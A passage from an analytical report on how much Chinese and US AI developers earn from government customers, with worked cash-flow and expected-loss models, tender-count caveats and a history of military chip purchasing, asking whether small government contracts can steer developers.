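Chinese local governments often pay their suppliers late. Many relied on income from selling land to property developers, which fell sharply after the property market slumped in 2021, and the central government limits how much they can borrow. Suppliers' bills are among the easier ones to postpone, because a small software company has few ways to force a city to pay.

Suppose a city orders an AI system for 10 million yuan. The developer spends 7 million on staff and equipment. The city accepts the system in December 2025, pays 3 million at once, and pays the rest over the next two years.

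| Million yuan | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue recorded | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit recorded | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cash received | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cash position on the project at year-end | −4 | 0 | +3 |

The developer reports its whole profit in 2025 but has no cash profit until 2027. In the meantime it has to borrow, sell shares or delay its own payments. If the city never pays the last 3 million, the project makes no profit, and the developer has to record the loss later.

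A developer in this position also has a reason to stay on good terms with the city, because the city can put pressure on it by paying slowly, without cancelling anything.

At the end of 2025 customers owed iFlytek 16.3 billion yuan, equal to 60% of the year's revenue, or about 219 days of sales, and more than a third of the company's assets. Some of this was due to timing, because iFlytek earned 37% of its revenue in the fourth quarter, when public customers accept projects, and many of those bills were not yet due. But even if all the fourth quarter's bills were unpaid, they would account for at most about 11.4 billion yuan, including value-added tax of up to 13%. Around 5 billion yuan of the debt was therefore probably more than three months old.

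Companies owe some of this money, so local governments are responsible for only part of it. iFlytek blames local governments for some of it, and said in its annual report that it had become more cautious about government projects that need a lot of customisation, earn low margins and take a long time to pay.

The company has passed much of the wait for payment on to its suppliers, which it owed 11.2 billion yuan. It also collected more than 27.4 billion yuan from customers in 2025, 4.5 billion more than in 2024, and the amount customers owed it grew more slowly than its sales.

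Public customers also make iFlytek's results uneven, because their projects bring in revenue late in the year while the company pays salaries every month. In 2025 iFlytek lost money in the first two quarters and earned 906 million yuan in the fourth, more than its profit for the whole year. A broker's note, *科大讯飞 (002230)* (2026), attributes iFlytek's lower-than-expected revenue in the first quarter of 2026 mainly to a late Spring Festival and the slow start of government projects.

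iFlytek calls its strategy strengthening C (consumers), deepening B (businesses) and being selective about G (government). KrASIA's *iFlytek H1 revenue rises 6.5%* (2026) describes it as a shift away from some government project work towards consumers and businesses. iFlytek still wants government customers because they give it a reputation that helps it sell to others. For example, a parent may trust a learning machine more if the local school already uses iFlytek's software.

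Consumer sales are not a safe replacement for government revenue. Sales of iFlytek's learning machines fell short of its plan in the first half of 2026 because memory chips became expensive and the machines ran short. Operating cash flow for the half-year was −945 million yuan, compared with −772 million a year earlier. iFlytek attributed this to spending on models and stockpiling chips. Operating cash flow was positive in the second quarter.

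State demand brings iFlytek perhaps a quarter to a third of its revenue and gives it reference customers across the country. But it also ties up cash that the company needs for training models. iFlytek spent 5.4 billion yuan on research and development in 2025.

### SenseTime's retreat from city contracts

Cities were once the largest buyers of SenseTime's software for recognising faces and vehicles in camera footage. Its "Smart City" business brought in about 2.1 billion yuan in 2021, or 46% of revenue. In 2022 that fell to about 1.1 billion yuan, or 29%, as local governments ran short of money and pandemic lockdowns delayed projects.

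SenseTime moved its staff and computing into generative AI without waiting for the cities to recover. This business, which includes language models and renting out computing power to train them, brought in about 2.4 billion yuan in 2024, or 64% of the company's revenue. In the first half of 2025 it brought in about 1.8 billion yuan, or 77%.

The 2.4 billion yuan is about eight times the language-model revenue that Frost & Sullivan credited to SenseTime for the same year. SenseTime counts much more than sales of its own models as generative AI revenue, including what other companies pay to train their models on its computers.

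These figures don't give SenseTime's government share directly, because public bodies such as state research institutes or city-owned data centres might also buy its generative AI. But the business that most clearly depended on cities had become a minor part of SenseTime by 2025. If public bodies bought everything in the 23% of revenue from outside generative AI and a tenth of the generative AI, the government share would have been about 31%. The real share was probably well below that, since the 23% included software for phone makers, cars and private buildings.

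SenseTime's old government business left it with large sums that it no longer expected customers to pay. Writing these down added to its losses for several years after the work was done. Clearing such unpaid bills can take a developer much longer than leaving the government market.

The state also helped SenseTime through share purchases, which do not count as revenue. In December 2021, days before the company's Hong Kong share offering, the US Treasury put it on an investment blacklist, and American investors had to withdraw. Investors that included state-backed Chinese funds bought a large part of the shares instead.

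### MiniMax's customers abroad

MiniMax had about $53 million in revenue in the first nine months of 2025. A little over a third came from its companion app, called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China, which lets people talk to invented characters. About a third came from Hailuo AI, which generates video, and about 29% came from sales of models to businesses and developers. More than 70% of total revenue came from outside mainland China.

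Government bodies have little use for companion apps, so any government revenue would have to come from the 29% of MiniMax's revenue that came from business sales. According to ChinaTalk, one of the company's largest business customers is almost certainly Yuewen, an online publisher backed by Tencent. If public bodies had accounted for 5% of business sales, the government share of MiniMax's revenue would have been about 1.4%, or less than $800,000.

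MiniMax has several reasons to avoid government work. It has focused its research on sound, images and video, and its products have reached 212 million people in more than 200 countries and regions. The average Talkie customer spent only about $5 in nine months, so MiniMax needs millions of small customers and a product that works the same for all of them. A city that wants a model installed on its own computers, with special features and a year to pay, would distract MiniMax from serving those customers.

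Foreign users may also care whether a companion app has ties to the Chinese state, since they tell it private things. Two of MiniMax's important subsidiaries are in Singapore, which may reassure these users.

A foreign state owns part of MiniMax through the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund that invested $65 million in the company's share offering. That was more than MiniMax's revenue in those nine months.

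The Chinese government has leverage over MiniMax even though little of the company's revenue comes from government. MiniMax's headquarters and much of its staff are in Shanghai, and it needs official approval to offer its chatbots in China.

### The large internet companies

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell cloud computing and models to public bodies, but disclose almost nothing about the size of these sales. Alibaba reports cloud computing as one segment, without separating public customers from private ones. Tencent combines its cloud revenue with revenue from payments and other financial services. Baidu reports revenue from its AI cloud but does not break it down by type of customer. ByteDance is private and publishes no accounts.

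The 2024 ranking gives a rough upper limit on government payments for language models alone. Alibaba earned 300 million yuan from selling them to businesses and public bodies, and Baidu earned 220 million. Tencent and ByteDance were outside the top five, so if Frost & Sullivan counted correctly, neither earned more than Baidu. Even if all these customers had been public bodies, their payments would have been 0.2% of Baidu's revenue and a few hundredths of 1% of Alibaba's or Tencent's.

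Ordinary cloud services could matter more. Alibaba's cloud business earned about 118 billion yuan in the year to March 2025. If public bodies bought a tenth of that, which is only a guess, they paid about 11.8 billion yuan, probably more than iFlytek earns from its public customers but only about 1.2% of Alibaba's total revenue. As at Alphabet, losing this revenue would matter much more to the managers of the cloud business than to the chief executive.

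State-owned telecom operators and Huawei run much of China's government cloud. A city that wants to keep its data with a state-owned company may choose one of the telecom operators over Alibaba. The operator can then install Alibaba's Qwen models, many of which are free to download.

### Tender counts

Chinese public bodies and state-owned enterprises publish many of their purchases as tenders, so analysts can count each company's wins. One tracker, Zhineng Chaocanshu, ranked iFlytek first for 2025 in both the number and the value of language-model projects. Its wins were worth 2.32 billion yuan, more than the next five companies' wins combined.

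Those five companies therefore won an average of less than 464 million yuan each. For Alibaba, that would be about 0.4% of a year's cloud revenue. We can't tell from this comparison how much each of the large internet companies won, but none of them can have won as much as iFlytek.

iFlytek published the tracker's results in its own annual report, and a company has every reason to quote the ranking in which it does best. It also uses shares of tenders to define which Chinese models count as "mainstream" when it claims that Spark is the only mainstream model trained entirely on Chinese chips.

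A tender's value is closer to a contract ceiling than to revenue, and three of iFlytek's own figures show how much these measures can differ.

| Measure of iFlytek's language-model business | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue from models, 2024, by Frost & Sullivan's count | 440 million yuan |
| Revenue from model access and its model platform, 2025 | 385 million yuan |
| Value of language-model tenders won, 2025 | 2,316 million yuan |

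The tenders are worth six times the 2025 platform revenue, partly because iFlytek will deliver some of these projects in 2026 or later. More of the gap probably comes from what the tenders include. When a hospital asks for "a large-model system", most of the price may go to servers, but the full price counts toward the tender total.

Tender counts also leave things out:

- Private companies rarely publish their purchases, so a tracker mostly covers public bodies and state-owned enterprises. The company that wins the most tenders may not sell the most models.
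- Cloud customers who pay by use usually do so without a new tender each time.
- Some notices give no price, and small purchases may need no tender.
- The winner may be an integrator or a telecom operator that installs another company's model.

The last of these makes tenders a particularly poor guide to DeepSeek.

### Government use of DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone download it, change it and sell services based on it without paying. Within weeks, the three state-owned telecom operators were offering DeepSeek's models on their clouds, and local governments were installing them. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, put R1 on its government network in February.

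For example, a city might pay 5 million yuan for an assistant that runs on a DeepSeek model and answers officials' questions about local regulations.

| Who is paid | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker | computers with AI chips | 3 million yuan |
| Integrator | connecting the model to the city's documents | 1.2 million yuan |
| Telecom operator | a year of hosting and maintenance | 0.8 million yuan |
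| DeepSeek | the model | nothing |

A tender tracker would credit the 5 million yuan to whichever company signed the contract, most likely the integrator or the operator. DeepSeek would record no government revenue from this city, although officials there may use its model every day. In a channel sale, by contrast, such as the Pentagon's use of Claude through Palantir, the developer gets paid.

DeepSeek earns money when customers use its API, and some public bodies may do so. But most prefer to run models on their own premises for privacy, and they can install DeepSeek's models without paying the company.

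iFlytek is one of the companies that earn from DeepSeek's models. Its platform offers more than 50 freely available models, including DeepSeek's, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM, alongside Spark. An agency that picks DeepSeek there pays iFlytek for the computing and the tools.

Free models make it harder for iFlytek to charge for Spark. Investors asked the company about DeepSeek's effect on its business in February 2025, and its directors later discussed how hard it had become to earn money from models now that others gave theirs away. The directors advised the company to keep spending on research and to deal with its less profitable installation projects. iFlytek can still charge for what a free model lacks, such as training on school curricula or court files, and for a model trained on Chinese chips.

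DeepSeek's position is almost the reverse of Anthropic's in its dispute with the Pentagon. A government that has never paid DeepSeek cannot threaten to stop, but DeepSeek cannot refuse a government's terms either. Anthropic could insist on its two prohibitions and withhold the next version of Claude. A ministry that has downloaded R1 can use it for surveillance or weapons without asking. DeepSeek has no contract to enforce and cannot take the model back, so it could only decline to publish its next one.

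## Whether a small customer can steer a large company

DeepSeek and Anthropic both earn very little from governments, but only Anthropic can withhold its models from a government whose terms it rejects. Government share of revenue can therefore explain at most part of a state's influence over a developer. The table lists the best available figure for each company. Some figures are only illustrative because nobody has published enough data to calculate the true share.

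| Company | Period | Government share or nearest figure | Kind of figure | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2026 | 0.1–0.5% | estimate from prices, user numbers and a few known contracts | weak |
| Anthropic | probably 2025 | under 1% | company's statement to investors | good for direct contracts, poor for channel sales |
| SpaceX, including xAI | 2025 | 20.9%, US federal agencies only | company accounts | strong for the group, poor for Grok |
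| SpaceX's AI business | 2025 | 0.06–1.4% | Pentagon obligations and ceiling divided by revenue | weak |
| Alphabet, including Google | 2025 | up to about 1.5% | generous estimate | weak, but the true share is almost certainly small |
| Zhipu | January–June 2025 | 24.9%, plus 11.5% from state-owned telecom operators | calculation from prospectus percentages | fairly good |
| iFlytek | 2025 | a quarter to a third, plus about 10% from state-owned enterprises | estimate from revenue by business line | moderate |
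| SenseTime | January–June 2025 | below about 31% | generous estimate | weak |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | about 1% or less | estimate from its mix of products | moderate |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | probably close to zero | inference from its free models | weak, because it publishes no accounts |
| Alibaba | year to March 2025 | about 1% | guess about its cloud customers | very weak |

Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance publish too little for even a rough figure.

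### The argument that small contracts cannot steer

The argument has three premises:

1. A company gives way to a customer only if refusing would cost it more than complying.
2. The cost of refusing is the loss of the contract.
3. The contract is tiny.

If all three are true, a government cannot steer a developer that earns little from it.

The third premise holds for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not for Zhipu and iFlytek, or for SpaceX as a whole. The day after the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* that losing a contract worth up to $200 million was not a huge blow to a company on track to earn at least $18 billion that year.

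Whether the first premise is true depends on what counts as a cost. If only money counts, Anthropic is a counterexample. It rejected the "lawful use" clause, though it told a court that the government's response could cost it billions of dollars. Some of its own staff might have left if it had complied, since Kahn reports that numerous employees of its rival OpenAI signed an open letter supporting its position. But it is hard to see how those departures could have cost Anthropic billions.

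If costs include anything managers care about, such as their own view of what is dangerous, the premise is true almost by definition. But then nobody can tell from a company's revenue how much a refusal costs it. A developer may also accept a government's terms because it has no objection to them.

How much losing a government contract matters also depends on who controls the company. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the directors, and a founder-owned company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders who wanted the Pentagon's money therefore could not replace the board.

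### What refusing can cost

The second premise is the weakest. A developer that refuses a government's terms risks losing the profit on the contract (C), the profit from commercial customers who leave to protect their own government business (K), and the profit on government work it would have won later (F). Multiplying each loss by its probability gives:

expected loss = (p₁ × C) + (p₂ × K) + (p₃ × F)

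Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, keeps half of each extra dollar as profit, and looks three years ahead. If it refuses a government demand, it will almost certainly lose its government contract, which pays $100 million a year. There is also a one-in-five chance that it will lose all its customers with military ties, who spend $2 billion a year, and an even chance that it will lose future government work averaging $500 million a year.

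| Loss | Profit at risk over three years | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | $150 million | 90% | $135 million |
| Commercial customers | $3 billion | 20% | $600 million |
| Future government work | $750 million | 50% | $375 million |
| Total | | | $1.11 billion |

The contract accounts for only 12% of the expected loss, and the commercial customers account for more than half.

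The inputs are hypothetical, but some have a basis in the Anthropic case. The $2 billion is the lower estimate of what customers with Pentagon ties were going to pay Anthropic in 2026. The $500 million is about 0.4% of the $140 billion that Kahn says the federal government spends on technology each year. The probability of losing the commercial customers is the hardest input to estimate, so the next table varies it and holds the others constant.

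| Chance of losing the commercial customers | Total expected loss | Largest part | Contract's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $570 million | future government work | 24% |
| 20% | $1.11 billion | commercial customers | 12% |
| 80% | $2.91 billion | commercial customers | 5% |

The contract would be the largest of the three losses only if the chance of losing the commercial customers fell below 4.5% and the chance of losing future government work fell below 18%. TBR reached a similar conclusion without a model, reasoning that Anthropic's warning of losses in the billions had to be about indirect effects, such as contractors moving away from Claude and slower sales to other agencies.

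The chance of losing commercial customers depends partly on what the law lets a government do to them. But their lawyers may advise caution long before a court rules. One analyst Kahn quotes expected every large company that worked with the Pentagon to ask whether Claude was worth the risk. When Anthropic refused, the bottom row of the table was still possible. The California injunction a month later probably moved Anthropic closer to the top row.

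The model leaves out the gains from refusing, such as the approval of customers and staff. It also treats a small chance of a huge loss the same as a certain moderate one, which few managers would do. Kahn noted that Hegseth's order might have forced Amazon, Google and Nvidia to sell their stakes in Anthropic, which was already hiring advisers for its share offering. A forced sale could have threatened the whole company.

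The model also leaves out the powers governments have over companies that sell them nothing. If an export restriction made the developer in the example stop all sales, it would lose about $27 million of profit a day, so five days would cost it as much as the expected loss of the three-year contract. After the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order. This was a guess, but his reasoning applies to any developer, whatever share of its revenue comes from government.

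### Why a small customer may matter more

In *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, Dubach argues that defence money changes companies even when it starts small. He expects AI developers to follow Lockheed Martin, which gets 92.5% of its revenue from government contracts, but in much less than the 50 years Lockheed took. He puts the government share of revenue at 2% for Anthropic and 5% for OpenAI but gives no source for either. Anthropic's prospectus contradicts the Anthropic figure, and the OpenAI figure is ten times the top of the range in the table above.

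Dubach's argument about classified work is stronger. A security clearance takes an average of 243 days, and a developer that wants classified contracts needs separate staff and buildings. He thinks that competitors could not quickly catch up with the first developer to put all this in place, and that replacing a supplier whose model was part of a classified system would be extremely expensive for the Pentagon.

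The Pentagon moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic in roughly seven months, so it could clearly replace a supplier, which limits the supplier's power over it. The developer may not be able to leave easily, because its cleared staff and secure buildings have few other uses and it loses most of that investment if the Pentagon goes elsewhere.

Security approvals give the government similar but weaker leverage over developers. TBR describes a Palantir programme, FedStart, that lets other companies use Palantir's approvals and pay by usage. Anthropic joined in 2025. A developer that sells this way spends less on approvals and loses less if the government stops buying from it, but it depends on Palantir.

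A government contract can also affect a developer's reputation with private customers. According to Mint, Anthropic's prospectus warns that Washington's attitude could affect its relationships with commercial customers and partners, a broader warning than companies usually give. SpaceX, by contrast, told investors that looking too close to the US government could put customers off.

Rival suppliers probably gave the Pentagon more power than any of these. OpenAI's deal gave it an alternative to Claude. Anthropic could still keep Claude out of mass surveillance by refusing, but its refusal would do little to prevent the surveillance itself once another developer supplied the same capability.

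Competition does not necessarily remove every limit. OpenAI said its agreement prohibited a third use, "high-stakes automated decisions" such as social credit systems, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies. If several developers had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use weaker models, but in February 2026 it needed only one developer to sign.

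### The Pentagon's AI budgets

If the Pentagon is about to spend far more on AI, future government work could become the largest part of the model. According to Dubach, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems for fiscal year 2026, the first time these had their own budget line. He compares this with a 2025 AI budget of $1.8 billion, but some of the sevenfold increase may come from adding autonomous systems to the total.

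The request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, is much larger.

| Item in the 2027 request | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI and joint command and control | $58.5 billion | computing, Maven and other systems that link commanders with weapons |
| "Sovereign AI arsenal", part of the line above | $46 billion over several years | AI capacity under government control |
| AI Arsenal, in a separate report | $29.5 billion | government-owned data centres, chips and supercomputers |
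| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $4.2 billion | computing that the government owns |
| DAWG, an office that tests autonomous systems | $54.6 billion | research and development, mostly on drones |

The first two amounts come from MeriTalk and the third from DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The two figures for the arsenal may differ because one covers several years, but neither outlet explains the difference. The items overlap, so the amounts cannot be added together.

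Much of this money depends on Congress passing a separate spending bill. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports that all of the $4.2 billion depends on that bill, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the DAWG request is in the base budget. DAWG received $225.9 million in 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) expected Congress to look closely at so large an increase.

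Little of the request is clearly for language models. MeriTalk lists continued development of GenAI.mil among its AI items, without a price. The developers' revenue from the budget would depend on how much of it went to models and how many companies shared it:

- If 1% of the $58.5 billion went to models and eight companies shared it equally, each would receive about $73 million, or 0.15% of OpenAI's $50 billion run rate.
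- If 10% went to models and two companies shared it equally, each would receive about $2.9 billion, or nearly 6% of that run rate.

The second case would make the Pentagon an important customer, but nothing published suggests that it plans to spend that much on models. The Pentagon has placed large orders before. By Dubach's account, Palantir's Maven contract grew from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion, and the Pentagon placed more than $3.9 billion of orders under its joint cloud contract within three years. Those orders went to an integrator and four cloud companies, and only some of the money could have reached model developers.

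Government-owned data centres could also make developers easier to replace. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the computers would support AI across the federal government. An agency that runs several companies' models on the government's own machines can drop one company without moving its data or changing its cloud provider.

### When the government bought every chip

The US government was once the only buyer of integrated circuits, chips with many electronic components on one piece of material. *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership* (Kreps, 2026) treats the chip as part of a recurring pattern in which the government helps pay for new technology. The figures below come from History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, and the government amounts for the first three years are estimates.

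| Year | Total US shipments | Shipments to the federal government | Government's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

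The government's spending rose 29-fold in six years, but its share of the market fell by almost two thirds. Anthropic's rapid growth would reduce the Pentagon's share of its revenue in the same way.

The market for integrated circuits began when NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962 and the Air Force chose them soon afterwards for its Minuteman II missile. According to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND study of the industry, high prices for the first units made it worthwhile to enter the business, and companies learned to make chips more cheaply by producing them in large volumes. The military also gave detailed feedback and wanted a second supplier for each chip, so companies had to share their know-how.

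Robert Noyce, who helped invent the integrated circuit and ran Fairchild's chip business, estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million of government spending had led to about $100 million of research, much of it at companies' own expense. He sold to the military, so he had a reason to praise its role, and nobody can know how much of the research would have happened anyway.

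The government had less success in choosing the technology. The Army, Navy and Air Force each paid for a different way to shrink electronics in the 1950s, and none of the three approaches led to the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first one without government money, although he knew the military wanted smaller devices. Bell Labs feared that the military would classify the transistor, so it told officials only a week before the public announcement in 1948.

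Military and space customers bought about half of the semiconductors that US suppliers sold in 1960, but only 10% in 1979. Chipmakers preferred the larger commercial market, where customers did not need chips that could survive radiation or stay in production for decades. By the late 1970s many military systems used semiconductors well behind the best commercial ones, and some defence contractors had started making their own chips.

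The Pentagon responded in 1979 with a research programme for very fast military chips, which eventually cost close to $1 billion. Slomovic reports that the main reason was the military's loss of technological leadership and "leverage". Intel refused to take part because it feared that security rules would restrict its commercial sales. It later developed similar technology with its own money and was growing by about 50% a year in 1988.

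The government also used other tools to influence the industry. Export licences and secrecy rules limited what contractors could do with the new military chips, and a 1986 agreement with Japan restricted cheap imports. According to *The Tunnel at the End of the Light* in Issues in Science and Technology, a Pentagon advisory group described chipmaking as a national security problem in 1987. Washington then put $100 million a year into Sematech, a research group to which chipmakers contributed another $150 million a year.

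When the military made up around 10% of the chip market, it could no longer get chipmakers to design their main products for its needs. If AI developers respond to revenue in the same way, a government that supplies less than 1% of their revenue should have even less influence on how they design models. But those percentages are industry-wide, and individual chipmakers may have depended on the military much more or much less.

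Changing a contract is also much cheaper than designing a new chip. A radiation-resistant chip needed its own design and production, whereas the Pentagon mostly wanted Anthropic to remove two prohibitions from its terms. A small customer is more likely to win a change that costs the supplier almost nothing, as long as the supplier does not object on principle.

Slomovic describes no punishment for Intel after it refused to join the military programme, but the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. Both companies sold mostly to private customers, so their government share of revenue cannot explain the difference. In 2026 the Pentagon was willing to use powers that did not depend on how much it bought.

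### China's other sources of influence

Public bodies in China buy enough from Zhipu and iFlytek that losing a contract would matter to either company, but they also have other kinds of influence that would work even on a company with no government customers.

| Source of influence | Example | Size | Works without government purchases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Zhipu, 2025 | about 157 million yuan | no |
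| State investment | three cities' investments in Zhipu, reported in March 2025 | 1.8 billion yuan | yes |
| Grants | iFlytek, 2025 | 636 million yuan | yes |
| Registration | chatbots open to the Chinese public | all of the product's revenue in China | yes |
| Computing | subsidised or state-run data centres | no published total | yes |

Registration reaches the most companies. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to follow national content rules. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities. Companies that ignore the rules can lose permission to operate.

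These rules do not cover models that an organisation uses only internally. A model that Zhipu installs for a ministry's staff may therefore be subject to fewer of them than MiniMax's companion app, even though MiniMax earns almost nothing from government. MiniMax's foreign sales reduce its exposure to Chinese regulators. At most about $16 million of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from the market they control directly.

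The three cities invested about eleven times as much in Zhipu as public bodies paid for its models in 2025. Zhipu needed the investment because its profit on those sales covered only about 2% of its research spending. Since listing in January 2026, it has also been able to raise money on the stock market, which makes each city fund less important.

Grants matter most to a company with thin profits. iFlytek's one-off grants in 2025 equalled only about 2% of its revenue but most of its net profit, so the state could sharply reduce its reported profit by cutting the grants, without cancelling any contracts.

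Computing may be the strongest of these for a developer that cannot serve all its customers. Zhipu has had more demand than computing power since February 2026, and US export controls make it hard to buy the best American chips. If Zhipu lost a tenth of its computing and its cloud revenue fell in proportion, it would lose about 173 million yuan a year at its March 2026 pace, slightly more than public bodies paid it in 2025. Much of its computing may come from private suppliers, which would weaken the state's hold over the company.

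A high government share may also result from close ties with the state. Zhipu's origins at Tsinghua, a state university, may have helped it win both public customers and state investors. If so, treating its government share and its state investment as separate signs of control would count the same relationship twice.

Comparing companies gives limited evidence about whether government customers can steer them. MiniMax and Zhipu must follow the same rules for public chatbots, though the government shares of their revenue differ by more than 20 percentage points, so Beijing does not need to buy from a company to control what its chatbot may show. iFlytek has become more selective about government projects, and SenseTime has moved most of its business away from selling to cities. Officials do not appear to have punished either company, so having public customers has not kept them from reducing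 that work.

A high share could still give the state more influence over what a developer builds. iFlytek built software for courts and prosecutors because justice agencies wanted it, and registration rules could not have created a product like that. Zhipu may offer a better test in 2026. If cloud growth cuts its government share to around 10% while its state investors stay, any change in the kinds of products it builds would suggest that government purchases had an influence separate from state investment. No Chinese developer has publicly refused a ministry's terms as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's, so there is no equivalent test of the consequences of refusing.

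### A federal stake in OpenAI

The United States may also start to use ownership to steer AI companies. In July 2026, SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the federal government 5% of the company, worth nearly $43 billion at its valuation of $852 billion. Public-sector customers are probably paying OpenAI between $35 million and $175 million in 2026, so the stake would be worth more than 240 times that year's payments. OpenAI has since sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, at which 5% would be worth $70 billion.

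The idea of a government stake in OpenAI came from the company. Altman reportedly raised it with President Trump in 2025 (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). He wants every large American AI developer to put 5% of its shares into a public fund like the one that pays Alaskans a dividend from oil revenue. SAN expects that creating such a fund would require an act of Congress.

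Trump said "I might" when TIME asked about the government taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed the idea with the administration. In late November, Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026) still described the OpenAI stake as a proposal.

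The terms of a stake would matter more than its size. The government owns almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel but has no seat on its board. It holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto decisions such as plant closures. No one has published comparable terms for OpenAI. With 5% of the votes and no special rights, the government could not outvote the other shareholders.

The US government can also influence a company in which it owns no stake. Mint reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, less than two weeks after removing him, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House. Nvidia also needs federal licences to sell some chips to China, and under those licences it pays the government part of the proceeds.

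A stake might even make the government less willing to punish OpenAI. An export restriction that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $4.3 billion on its shares, while the same restriction on a rival would cost it nothing and might help OpenAI. Critics quoted by Thubron object that the government would be both shareholder and regulator. Altman's wider plan would reduce this bias by giving the government the same percentage of every large developer, but when SAN reported the plan, none of the other developers had said whether they would take part.
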